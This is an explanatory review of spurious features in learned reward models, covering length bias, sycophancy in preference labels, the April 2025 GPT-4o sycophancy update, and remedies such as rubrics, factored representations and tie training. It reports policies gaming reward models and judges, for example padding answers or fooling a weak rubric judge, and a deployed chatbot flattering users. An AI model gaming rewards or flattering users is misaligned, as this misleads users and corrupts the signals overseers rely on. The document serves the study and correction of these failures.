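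Changing the scene is another way to tell which feature explains a correction. If a cup stands beside a laptop, pulling a robot's arm away from the laptop also pulls it away from the cup. In a small simulated study, *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) found that such corrections did not teach any of their four models that only the laptop mattered. The researchers then kept the robot's movement fixed and moved the laptop instead. One model now learned roughly the right preference, two learned to avoid too wide an area, and the fourth still failed to connect the preference with the laptop.

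### Larger models and real people

Tien and colleagues' reward model for Reacher had only about 10,000 parameters and started from random weights. A large pretrained model might already represent the difference between feeding someone and waving a spoon behind their head, so it may not make these particular mistakes.

Large models still make mistakes that a policy can exploit. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used a pretrained vision-language model to judge whether a simulated robot had completed an assembly task. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the object. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a similar mistake by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's robotics model. It gave the maximum score to a run that ended with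 a toy monkey held above a towel instead of clearly placed on it.

These two models did not learn their rewards from comparisons of the task, so their errors are evidence for the third premise more than the fourth. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) describes a weakness closer to the fourth. According to the paper, reward models trained on large sets of robot demonstrations tend to overfit to appearances and give wrong scores to scenes that look different but mean the same thing.

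Evidence from real people is scarcer. For *Masked IRL*, a different group (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,200 demonstrations from two experts who guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug. The reward model received 19 numbers about the scene, and only some of them mattered for any one preference. A model trained to ignore the numbers that a language model had marked as irrelevant chose better runs, with 45% less regret than a model trained without this guidance. This suggests that irrelevant inputs also cause problems when the data comes from people, though demonstrations are a different kind of evidence from comparisons and two experts are a small sample.

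Human comparisons could make the problem worse than it was in these simulations. Mislabeling fewer than 3% of comparisons was enough to damage Tien and colleagues' policies. Ziegler and colleagues disagreed with one another far more often than that, though partly because their tastes differed or the texts were nearly tied. People's mistakes may also be systematic rather than random, such as a consistent preference for longer answers, and a reward model can learn a systematic mistake as if it were part of the true reward.

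## Spurious features in language-model reward models

For chatbot answers, nobody knows the true reward or has a full list of the features a language model uses. Researchers instead use questions with known answers, compare reward models' choices with people's, or edit an answer so that only one property changes. They have studied length for longer than any other feature because it is the easiest to measure.

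### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people judged long answers to general questions. In Stack, the technical answer with more upvotes counted as the better of two. In RLCD, a language model followed instructions to write one good reply and one bad one. The researchers then used each reward model to train a policy.

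| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that favour the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of score and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The preference labels favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward model's scores rose steeply with length. On WebGPT, almost all of the policy's gain in reward came from writing longer answers rather than better answers of the same length. That estimate is rough because the answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. With a stronger KL penalty they overlapped more, and length still accounted for about 85% of the gain.

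A weak tendency in the labels can become a strong one in the scores. Suppose a reward model has learned only that people choose the longer answer 56% of the time. It then gives the longer answer in every pair the higher score. The gap is small, about 0.24 on the Bradley–Terry scale, but best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores. Singhal and colleagues' reward models had apparently learned little besides length. For most training pairs the gap in score stayed near zero, and where it was large, the longer answer usually had the higher score, even when the shorter one was labelled better.

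To test whether imbalanced labels caused reward to correlate with answer length, Singhal and colleagues dropped comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT the correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62, so label imbalance can't be the whole explanation there.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with a formula that looked only at length. On WebGPT, language-model judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting policy 56% of the time, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges may have had their own bias towards length, but the longest of eight answers from the starting policy won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these answers were longer still. Singhal and colleagues suspect that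 the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to add description to make its answers longer.

Developers have since tried to correct reward models' preference for long answers, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models, four of them close to the best available, on school maths problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming more correct. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded correct answer (about 480 words). Padding should not affect how often a reward model picks the correct answer over the wrong one, but it did for all five. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, picked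 it less often.

The absolute correlation between score and length averaged 0.10 across the five models on general prompts with 64 candidate answers each. This is far below the 2023 figures, though the prompts and answers also differed.

### When a longer answer is better

Calling length spurious assumes that the true reward doesn't depend on it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption precise by defining a feature as spurious if, once we know the prompt and all the other listed features, knowing it doesn't change the expected true reward. Whether length is spurious therefore depends on which other features are listed, as it did for the signed gap in the feeding task. Length counts as relevant if it carries information about thoroughness, but it may become spurious once thoroughness is listed.

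The value of a longer answer also depends on the prompt. Someone who asks for the name of South Africa's president gains nothing from 300 extra words, but someone preparing for a job interview might. If most training prompts ask for advice, a reward model with a single weight for length will learn a positive one. The model will then overrate long answers to factual questions and may still underrate long answers to requests for advice. Setting the weight to zero would fix the first error but make the second worse.

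Some audits therefore check whether an answer's length is justified. *BiasReducer* (2026) has a language model flag an answer as too wordy only if it is "substantially longer than the request warrants". *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters instead. A character count is exact but treats useful and useless words alike, while the language model's judgment may reflect its own bias toward long answers.

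Correlations that pool different prompts are even harder to interpret. Fein and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between length and the DeBERTa-based model's scores across the answers in a general benchmark. Part of this could come from prompts that tend to get both long answers and high scores, which is harmless because it doesn't affect the choice between answers to the same prompt.

### Rewriting one property at a time

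Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested length and four other features by editing answers. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to strengthen the feature (for example, by making it longer), and then rewrite that version to weaken the feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that any quirks of GPT-4o's rewriting would appear in both.

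Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote was taken as the human preference. Four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork collection of about 80,000 comparisons, scored the same pairs. The models favoured the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people favoured it 33.7% of the time. The models favoured the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They favoured the vaguer version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs. Across all five features, they disagreed with the majority 39.4% of the time.

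Formatting was the exception, because people favoured the version with more structure, such as a list, about as often as the models, which favoured it 89.5% of the time. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, people also chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one. So the reward models seem to have learned a preference that people really have, at least for these questions. A policy can still overuse formatting, as Eisenstein and colleagues' policy did with lists.

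The labels themselves were misleading about jargon. When only one answer in a training pair contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time, possibly because experts use technical terms and also give better answers. The models' 47.5% is close to that figure. But people disliked jargon when it was the only difference between two answers. Specialists might have minded it less, since the judges were online workers and the rewriting prompt had asked for language suited to a technical audience.

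The bias towards length is harder to attribute to the labels. The correlation between length and people's choices was about the same in the training sample as in the rewritten pairs, where people mostly chose the shorter version. The models must have acquired the bias less directly, from other features that go with length or from pretraining. The same comparison suggests that the labels didn't cause the bias towards vagueness either, but the evidence is weaker. Three of the researchers judged those pairs themselves, and in their published example the vague answer is also a series of short labelled points, so the models may have scored it higher because of its format.

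Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models amplify small patterns in their data. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. This is good evidence of a mismatch, but it doesn't show how large the errors in the scores are, because when two answers differ in only one feature, even a tiny weight on that feature decides the model's choice.

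### Confident tone

A reward model should score a correct answer higher when it is stated directly, which people often find more useful, and a wrong answer higher when it is hedged, because the hedge warns the reader. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to questions about maths, general knowledge and common sense. All five usually scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge. Hedging only the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

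In a second test, Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to the correct answer and recorded which version each reward model scored highest. A good reward model would give the high-confidence version the highest score on questions it can answer itself. The correlation between scoring that version highest and being able to answer the question was 0.35 for the best model and almost zero for the one based on DeBERTa. These tests don't show whether the preference for confidence came from the training labels or from pretraining.

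### Agreement with the user

A chatbot is sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A logistic regression on these features predicted the workers' choices correctly in 71.3% of new comparisons, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

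Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because the correction gave no explanation while the sycophantic answer was the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer. For the hardest misconceptions, the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

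A regression that counts all agreement together can't separate sycophancy from agreement with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid. They measured how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less.

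| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

In HH-RLHF, people preferred agreement mostly when the user's claim was valid. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, the preference for agreement was strongest for moral or personal claims that were invalid. This preference nearly vanished in Community Alignment, whose annotators were recruited in five countries to capture a range of values. The labels therefore encourage some sycophancy, but how much depends on who gives them and what they are asked to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even fair labels can do harm, because a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general if most users in the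 data are right.

Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't necessarily keep spurious features out of the reward model. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma compared answers using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

Current reward models vary widely in how often they favor an answer suggested by the user. Fein and colleagues tested this by adding a user's suggestion to questions that each model could answer correctly. The table shows how often each model then gave the suggested answer the highest score.

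| Reward model | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The first column should be zero. The two Llama models have the same size and base family, but one followed wrong suggestions almost twice as often as the other, so the preference data and training method probably matter a lot. Size seems to help too, since the two Qwen models differ mainly in size. The DeBERTa-based model followed right and wrong suggestions about equally often, so any suggestion may simply have made its scores less reliable. All five are public models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the reward models inside commercial chatbots may behave differently.

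### Why more labels may not help

According to *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026), models can rely on spurious features in two ways, even with unlimited comparisons. Preferred answers may have more of the spurious feature on average, or the feature may correlate with something people do care about, so the model attributes part of its effect to the spurious feature. Both patterns exist in the population the comparisons come from, so a larger sample from the same population has them too.

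This can't always hold. If the Bradley–Terry formula described people's choices perfectly and the model could represent everything they care about, enough varied comparisons would reduce the weight on length to zero. But real reward models measure qualities such as thoroughness imperfectly, so length helps predict what they miss. Moya and colleagues analyze methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, but those methods fit an implied reward with the same formula.

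### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A deployed chatbot went wrong in much this way after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's notice about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

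OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings are often useful, but they can favour agreeable answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

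OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. Thumbs-up ratings were also among the measures in the user trial. If users reward flattery, a trial that relies on their approval will miss the problem for the same reason that a reward signal built from their approval does. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before but had no test for it in its release process. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

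### Finding features that nobody has listed

OpenAI at least knew what sycophancy was. To find features that nobody suspects, researchers have to start from the reward model itself.

One approach is to have a language model label many features and then see which ones predict the scores. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this for 19 features and the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF. They fitted

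score = constant for the prompt + Σ β_j × (1 if feature j is present, 0 if not) + error

so that β_j is the number of points that go with feature j when the others stay the same. They did it for two versions of a small reward model, one trained without HH-RLHF and one with it. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while the coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The liking for eloquence therefore came from somewhere else, and HH-RLHF weakened it.

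This method can reveal unexpected effects, but only of features that someone has thought to list. It also cannot reliably separate the effects of features that usually occur together. Sharma and colleagues used one feature for matching the user's stated beliefs and another for matching the user's implied beliefs, but the two overlapped so much that the researchers could trust only their combined effect. A coefficient is also still a correlation, so a feature missing from the list may be the real cause.

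Researchers can search for spurious features without listing candidates in advance by having the reward model score every token (a word or word fragment that a model can produce) as a complete answer to a question. They then read the top and bottom of the ranking. Christian and colleagues used such a ranking to expose the values that reward models inherit from pretraining. The search is exhaustive only for one-token answers. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token answers, and features such as length, lists and hedging don't show up in a single token.

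A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a network's internal activations from a long list of components, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these components have a recognisable meaning. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a post on an online forum, describes a search through 32,000 components in each of six layers of a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF. The researchers used a fast approximation to pick out the 300 components that seemed to affect the score most, then removed them one at a time to measure the real effect.

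Some of the results would have been hard to guess. The score fell when an answer contained a web address and rose when the chatbot told the user "You're right" and admitted a mistake, even if it had made none. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a statement that Paris is the capital of France also raised the score.

A reader of the post traced the low scores for web addresses to the labels. In the training comparisons, "https://" appeared only in the rejected answer 940 times and only in the preferred one 199 times. The reader also found a milder imbalance for "I don't know", which appeared only in the rejected answer 230 times and only in the preferred one 165 times. Many of those rejected answers may have been the worse ones for other reasons, so the count doesn't prove that people penalize honest doubt.

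Removing the components rarely accounted for the whole difference in score, and the autoencoders worked poorly in the later layers, which are closest to the final score. The search also covered only the 2,000 comparisons with the largest gaps in score, so it could have missed features that matter in other comparisons. Another reader asked whether it would be just as effective to read the highest-scoring answers, guess what they have in common and test the guess by editing. The post didn't compare the two methods.

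Even these methods may miss a feature that has no simple description. To gauge how closely an answer matched the style of each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues measured how much more likely that model was to write the answer than the other nine were. All five reward models' scores correlated with these measures. The average absolute correlation was only about 0.1, but correlations for individual language models reached 0.2 to 0.4. A reward model can therefore favour answers that sound like a particular language model, and someone reading those answers might not notice what they share.

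## Limiting the features a reward model can use

If irrelevant and spurious features cause errors in a reward model, one remedy is to give it fewer features. An l1 penalty does this automatically, but it can't distinguish a spurious feature from a relevant one correlated with it. That requires outside knowledge, which can come from a designer's list, a written rubric, a measurement of the spurious feature, or pairs of answers that people judge equally good.

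### Choosing features by hand

In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023), Go, Kruszewski and colleagues built a chatbot reward model from 13 features, such as helpfulness, factuality, readability and repetitiveness. A language model scored every answer on each feature, and a logistic regression fitted the weights to people's comparisons. With length as an added feature, the reward model had only 14 weights to learn. By Cover's formula, 10,000 error-free comparisons would leave about 0.14% of new comparisons ambiguous for a weighted sum of 14 features.

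The learned rewards were stable, as expected with so few weights. Go and colleagues trained two reward models on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons, used one to pick the best of up to 256 answers, and scored its choices with the other. The two models' scores stayed much closer together than those of two standard reward models.

The researchers also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, and had Claude 2 compare that pick with a randomly chosen answer. The table shows how often Claude 2 judged the pick to be better.

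| Reward model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Feature list, scored by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Feature list, scored by Flan-T5 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Standard model built on Flan-T5 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two Flan-T5 rows, which share a language model and data. The list helped a lot on HH-RLHF, but the difference on SHP is within the margin of error. Claude's judgments may also favor the qualities that the list's writers valued, in which case human judges would have seen a smaller benefit.

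This approach works if the list covers what people care about and the language model measures it correctly. A developer can partly check both conditions by training an unrestricted reward model on the same data. If the unrestricted model predicts held-out comparisons better, the list is missing something or the measurements are poor. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) gives some evidence that lists like this one are incomplete. Its automatically generated features performed about as well as the same number of hand-chosen ones, and better when more of them were used. But held-out comparisons can't show how well a language model measures factuality in the unusual answers that optimisation produces. That measurement is also a learned function, and a policy may find answers that it scores too highly.

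### Writing a rubric for each prompt

A rubric is a list of features for a single prompt. For a medical question, one criterion might be that the answer tells the patient to seek emergency care. A language model acting as a judge checks each criterion, and the reward is usually the weighted share that the answer meets:

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The rubric specifies the weights, so nothing has to be fitted to comparisons. Any quality the rubric leaves out has a weight of zero.

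Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and science rubrics. They separated gaps in the rubric from errors by the judge, the model that marks which criteria an answer meets. To find the judge's errors, they had three frontier models from different companies check the same criteria. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the trained model learned to fool it. Of the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met, the share that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

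The stronger judge did not fix the gaps in the rubric. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers without it. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics improved from 26.6 to 32.1 on a benchmark's case-specific criteria but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on doctor-written criteria not used in training. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor shouldn't be buried in a long text.

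Part of the problem was the weighted sum, which lets minor criteria make up for a major one. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for telling a parent to call an ambulance and 2 points for each of six pieces of ordinary advice. An answer that recommends the ambulance and includes the two most relevant pieces of advice gets 9 points, while an answer with all six pieces of advice but no ambulance gets 12. If the rubric instead gives points for the ambulance and those two pieces of advice only when all three are present, the first answer still gets 9 points and the second gets 8.

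The researchers measured this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it. They then grouped the criteria without changing the wording and counted a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the lost 28 points. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost nothing. Their full method also cancels a group's points if the answer makes a serious mistake, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

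Rubrics did better in some other domains. Two judges who compared answers without a rubric both preferred the untrained model in medicine, but the trained one for writing and, less clearly, for dialogue. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random share of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy can't rely on a template that satisfies a fixed list. This may make the listed criteria harder to exploit, but it can't supply criteria missing from the rubric.

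### Splitting a learned representation

In a standard reward model, the features are unnamed coordinates, so nobody can simply cross out the irrelevant ones. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, train a network to split the language model's vector into two parts, one for what people care about and one for everything else. The training combines several goals:

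- The scoring head has to predict people's choices from the relevant part alone.
- A penalty limits how much information the relevant part can hold.
- Another head tries to predict people's choices from the other part, and the network adjusts that part to make it fail.
- A decoder has to rebuild the original vector from both parts, which discourages the network from throwing information away.

Yang and colleagues tested the method by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both. A standard reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than after training on clean data, while the new model's was 1.7 points lower. In a separate experiment on maths problems, a policy trained with the new reward model gave the right final answer 74.0% of the time, compared with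 67.8% for one trained with a standard reward model and 66.9% before reinforcement learning.

The training goals don't fully explain why the method resisted the phrase. If the researchers added the phrase to each answer independently, a model could be right 80% of the time in training by picking the answer with the phrase and guessing when both or neither had it. The method discourages the "other" part from holding anything that predictive, so if the network keeps the information at all, training favors storing it in the part that determines the reward. The labels don't mark the phrase as spurious, and the method doesn't guarantee that the split is right. A developer can test the split with features they already suspect, although a model that ignores one spurious feature may rely more on another.

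### When a split has a guarantee

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves conditions under which a method can correctly separate spurious factors from the rest. One theorem requires a measurement of the spurious feature, such as the length of each answer. It assumes that hidden factors generate the text and that the text preserves all the information about them. The method keeps the factors that are statistically independent of the measurement and discards the others. With unlimited data, it can recover the independent factors if the measurement affects the discarded ones strongly enough that any event that depends on them has different probabilities for at least two values of the measurement.

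A developer can't check that condition directly, because nobody observes the hidden factors. Even when it holds, the method may discard something people want. If longer answers tend to be more thorough, thoroughness isn't independent of length, so the method removes both. A developer can check for this problem by having people rate a sample of answers for thoroughness and seeing whether the ratings vary with length.

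Another theorem needs no measurement, but it needs several labellers whose preferences differ enough. It assumes that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors, and shows that the factors all the labellers use can be recovered. These are the right factors if every labeller cares about everything relevant and no spurious factor influences all of them. The labels can't confirm that these conditions hold, because a confident tone that sways every labeller looks the same in the data as a quality they all want.

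Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a measurement. In one experiment, the reward model had to classify shoe reviews as positive or negative. In the training data, the positive reviews were about colour and the negative ones about size, and this pattern was weaker or reversed in the test sets. The new method's accuracy on its worst test set was 60%, compared with 31% for a standard reward model.

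Most of that improvement doesn't seem to come from discarding the spurious factors. A reward model that used all the factors the method had found reached 55%, and one that used only the supposedly spurious factors reached 53%. Those factors probably also contained information about whether the review was positive, because a model that judged by colour and size alone would have done far worse than chance when the pattern reversed.

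### Training on ties

Developers can also leave all the features in place and show the reward model that some of them don't matter. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in spurious features. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, propose adding ties to the training data and choosing the "preferred" answer at random. If the model predicts a gap of m between the two answers, its average penalty is

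−½ [ log σ(m) + log σ(−m) ]

which is lowest when m is 0. The two answers have the same relevant features, so only spurious features can create a gap, and training reduces their weights.

For example, suppose length is the only feature and people choose the longer answer 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives the longer answer a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With as many ties as ordinary comparisons, the longer answer wins 55% of the time overall and the lead falls to 0.20. With ten times as many ties, the lead falls to 0.04, and adding more ties shrinks it further but never to zero.

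*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) tries to cancel the bias instead. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. For each tie, the method marks the response in the usually winning style as the loser, and it weights these labels to cancel the bias at the start of training. This doesn't remove the weight that a style gains by correlating with a relevant feature.

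Moya, Semendinger and colleagues prove that ties can reduce the error that remains even with unlimited ordinary comparisons. Their proof covers weighted sums whose predicted gaps stay small, and it relies on a technical stability assumption. A developer can measure the gaps, but it is harder to meet the requirement that the tied options really are equally good and that people would remain indifferent however much the spurious features changed. Asking people to judge the pairs helps only as far as their judgement is reliable. In a discussion of the forum post *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, one participant accepts that the method can't go beyond the quality signal used to find the ties. If careful judges make the same mistake as hurried ones, ties based on their judgements won't correct it.

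Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already gives both answers the same score, so in *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues train on the ties for which the model predicts the largest gaps between scores. They prove that this is the best choice on average among methods that use only these gaps, provided that the differences between tied answers follow a particular normal distribution and the ties have little total weight in training. A developer can limit that weight but can't fully check the distribution, because it describes spurious features that nobody has measured.

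Two experiments tested the rule on a small Llama model trained with DPO. In one, the model recommended a hotel. Price, distance and star rating mattered, while seven other details, such as the age of the building, predicted the better hotel in training and the worse one in the test. The model was right 92.1% of the time with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In the other experiment, safe answers usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

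The researchers knew the spurious features in both tasks, so they could create ties by changing them. Real data would need another source of reliable ties, and the paper doesn't identify one. Choosing the pairs with the largest predicted gaps could also backfire if some of the ties are false. A good reward model should predict a large gap when one answer really is better, so the rule may select the false ties.

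### When the list is too short

Robot experiments have shown that hiding a relevant feature can make a reward model rely on spurious ones. A feature list can also be too restrictive when it contains the right measurements in the wrong form. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) started with four hand-written features for a simulated car: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading straight and avoiding collisions. The speed feature penalised any departure from one fixed speed, so a positive weight on it couldn't describe someone who prefers to drive more slowly.

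Katz and colleagues added one feature to an original four. A small neural network learned it from the car's position, heading, speed and distance from another car. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions about which of two drives they preferred. The researchers used 70 answers to train the network and 30 to choose among different versions of it, then tested the results on 75 new comparisons per driver. The extra feature improved accuracy by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. The exception was the driver whose choices the original four features already predicted best. Adding more learned features did not significantly improve the results.

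The learned feature used much the same measurements as the hand-written ones, so it mainly added a more flexible way to combine them. Although it was a single feature, its network had about 600 adjustable parameters. Even so, 70 comparisons were enough to make it useful.

Restricting features automatically can also go wrong. Yang and colleagues compared their method with InfoRM, a reward model that limits how much information passes from the language model to the reward. On maths comparisons, InfoRM was almost as accurate as a standard reward model, at 66.1% against 67.9%. But after reinforcement learning with InfoRM, the policy solved only 48.0% of the problems, down from 66.9% before, and the predicted reward diverged sharply from the true results during training. InfoRM's accuracy on comparisons was a poor predictor of this failure, though its own developers might have got better results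 from it, since it was a competing method in this experiment.

### When people's preferences form a cycle

A longer list of features may expose disagreements that no single reward can represent. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show this in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* with three answers and two yes-or-no features. If the features are, for example, whether an answer contains a list and whether it contains a warning, then answer A has only a list, B has only a warning, and C has both. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

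Nobody has to be inconsistent for this to happen. Three annotators with these rankings would produce the same cycle:

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A reward model that sees only whether an answer has a list can't distinguish A from C. It has to give them the same score and predict that people will split evenly between them, although two thirds prefer C. With both features it can tell all three answers apart, but it still can't match the preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds preference means a gap of log 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to 2.08, but for any reward function they add up to zero:

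(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

Dong and colleagues prove that the same two problems account for all of a reward model's excess loss, meaning the amount by which its average penalty exceeds the lowest possible one. Let p be the share of people who prefer one answer to another, and let p̃ be the average of p over all the pairs that look the same to the reward model. Then

excess loss = average KL(p ‖ p̃) + average KL(p̃ ‖ σ(r(A) − r(B)))

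where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and A and B now stand for any two answers. The first average is the embedding loss, the information lost because the representation is too coarse. The second is the agreement cost, the part of the preferences visible to the model that its reward fails to match.

In the example, whether the model has one feature or two, the best reward gives all three answers the same score and has an excess loss of 0.057 for each pair of different answers. This loss is all embedding loss with one feature and all agreement cost with two. The second feature therefore reveals the disagreement without making the best possible reward worse.

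Dong and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the total:

excess loss ≥ 2e + ½ℓ²P

Here e is the average squared difference between p and p̃, and P is the probability that three random answers form a cycle, weighted by p̃(1 − p̃) for the most one-sided of the three pairs. The limit counts only cycles in which every preference has at least a chosen strength, and ℓ is the Bradley–Terry gap for that strength. The limit applies to rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than the preferences available to the model. In the example with both features, e is 0, ℓ is 0.69 and P is about 0.049, so the limit is 0.012. The actual excess loss is 0.038, because the average includes cases where the same answer is drawn twice.

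As the representation gets finer, e can't increase. The probability of a cycle may rise or fall, but Dong and colleagues prove that a lower bound on it can't decrease. This shows why extra features eventually stop helping when people's combined preferences contain cycles.

More comparisons can't make a single reward model match all three preferences. Even a million comparisons of each pair would only give a more precise estimate of two thirds for each preference, and the three reward gaps these imply still wouldn't add up to zero, as a single reward requires. Three separate reward models, one for each annotator, could represent all three rankings. Training the representation together with the reward isn't guaranteed to help. Dong and colleagues analyse repeated training in which high-scoring answers become more common each round. Neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles has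 to fall, and the process can settle only when every answer still in the data has the same reward.

Tests of the theory used simulated preferences, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot answers. As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

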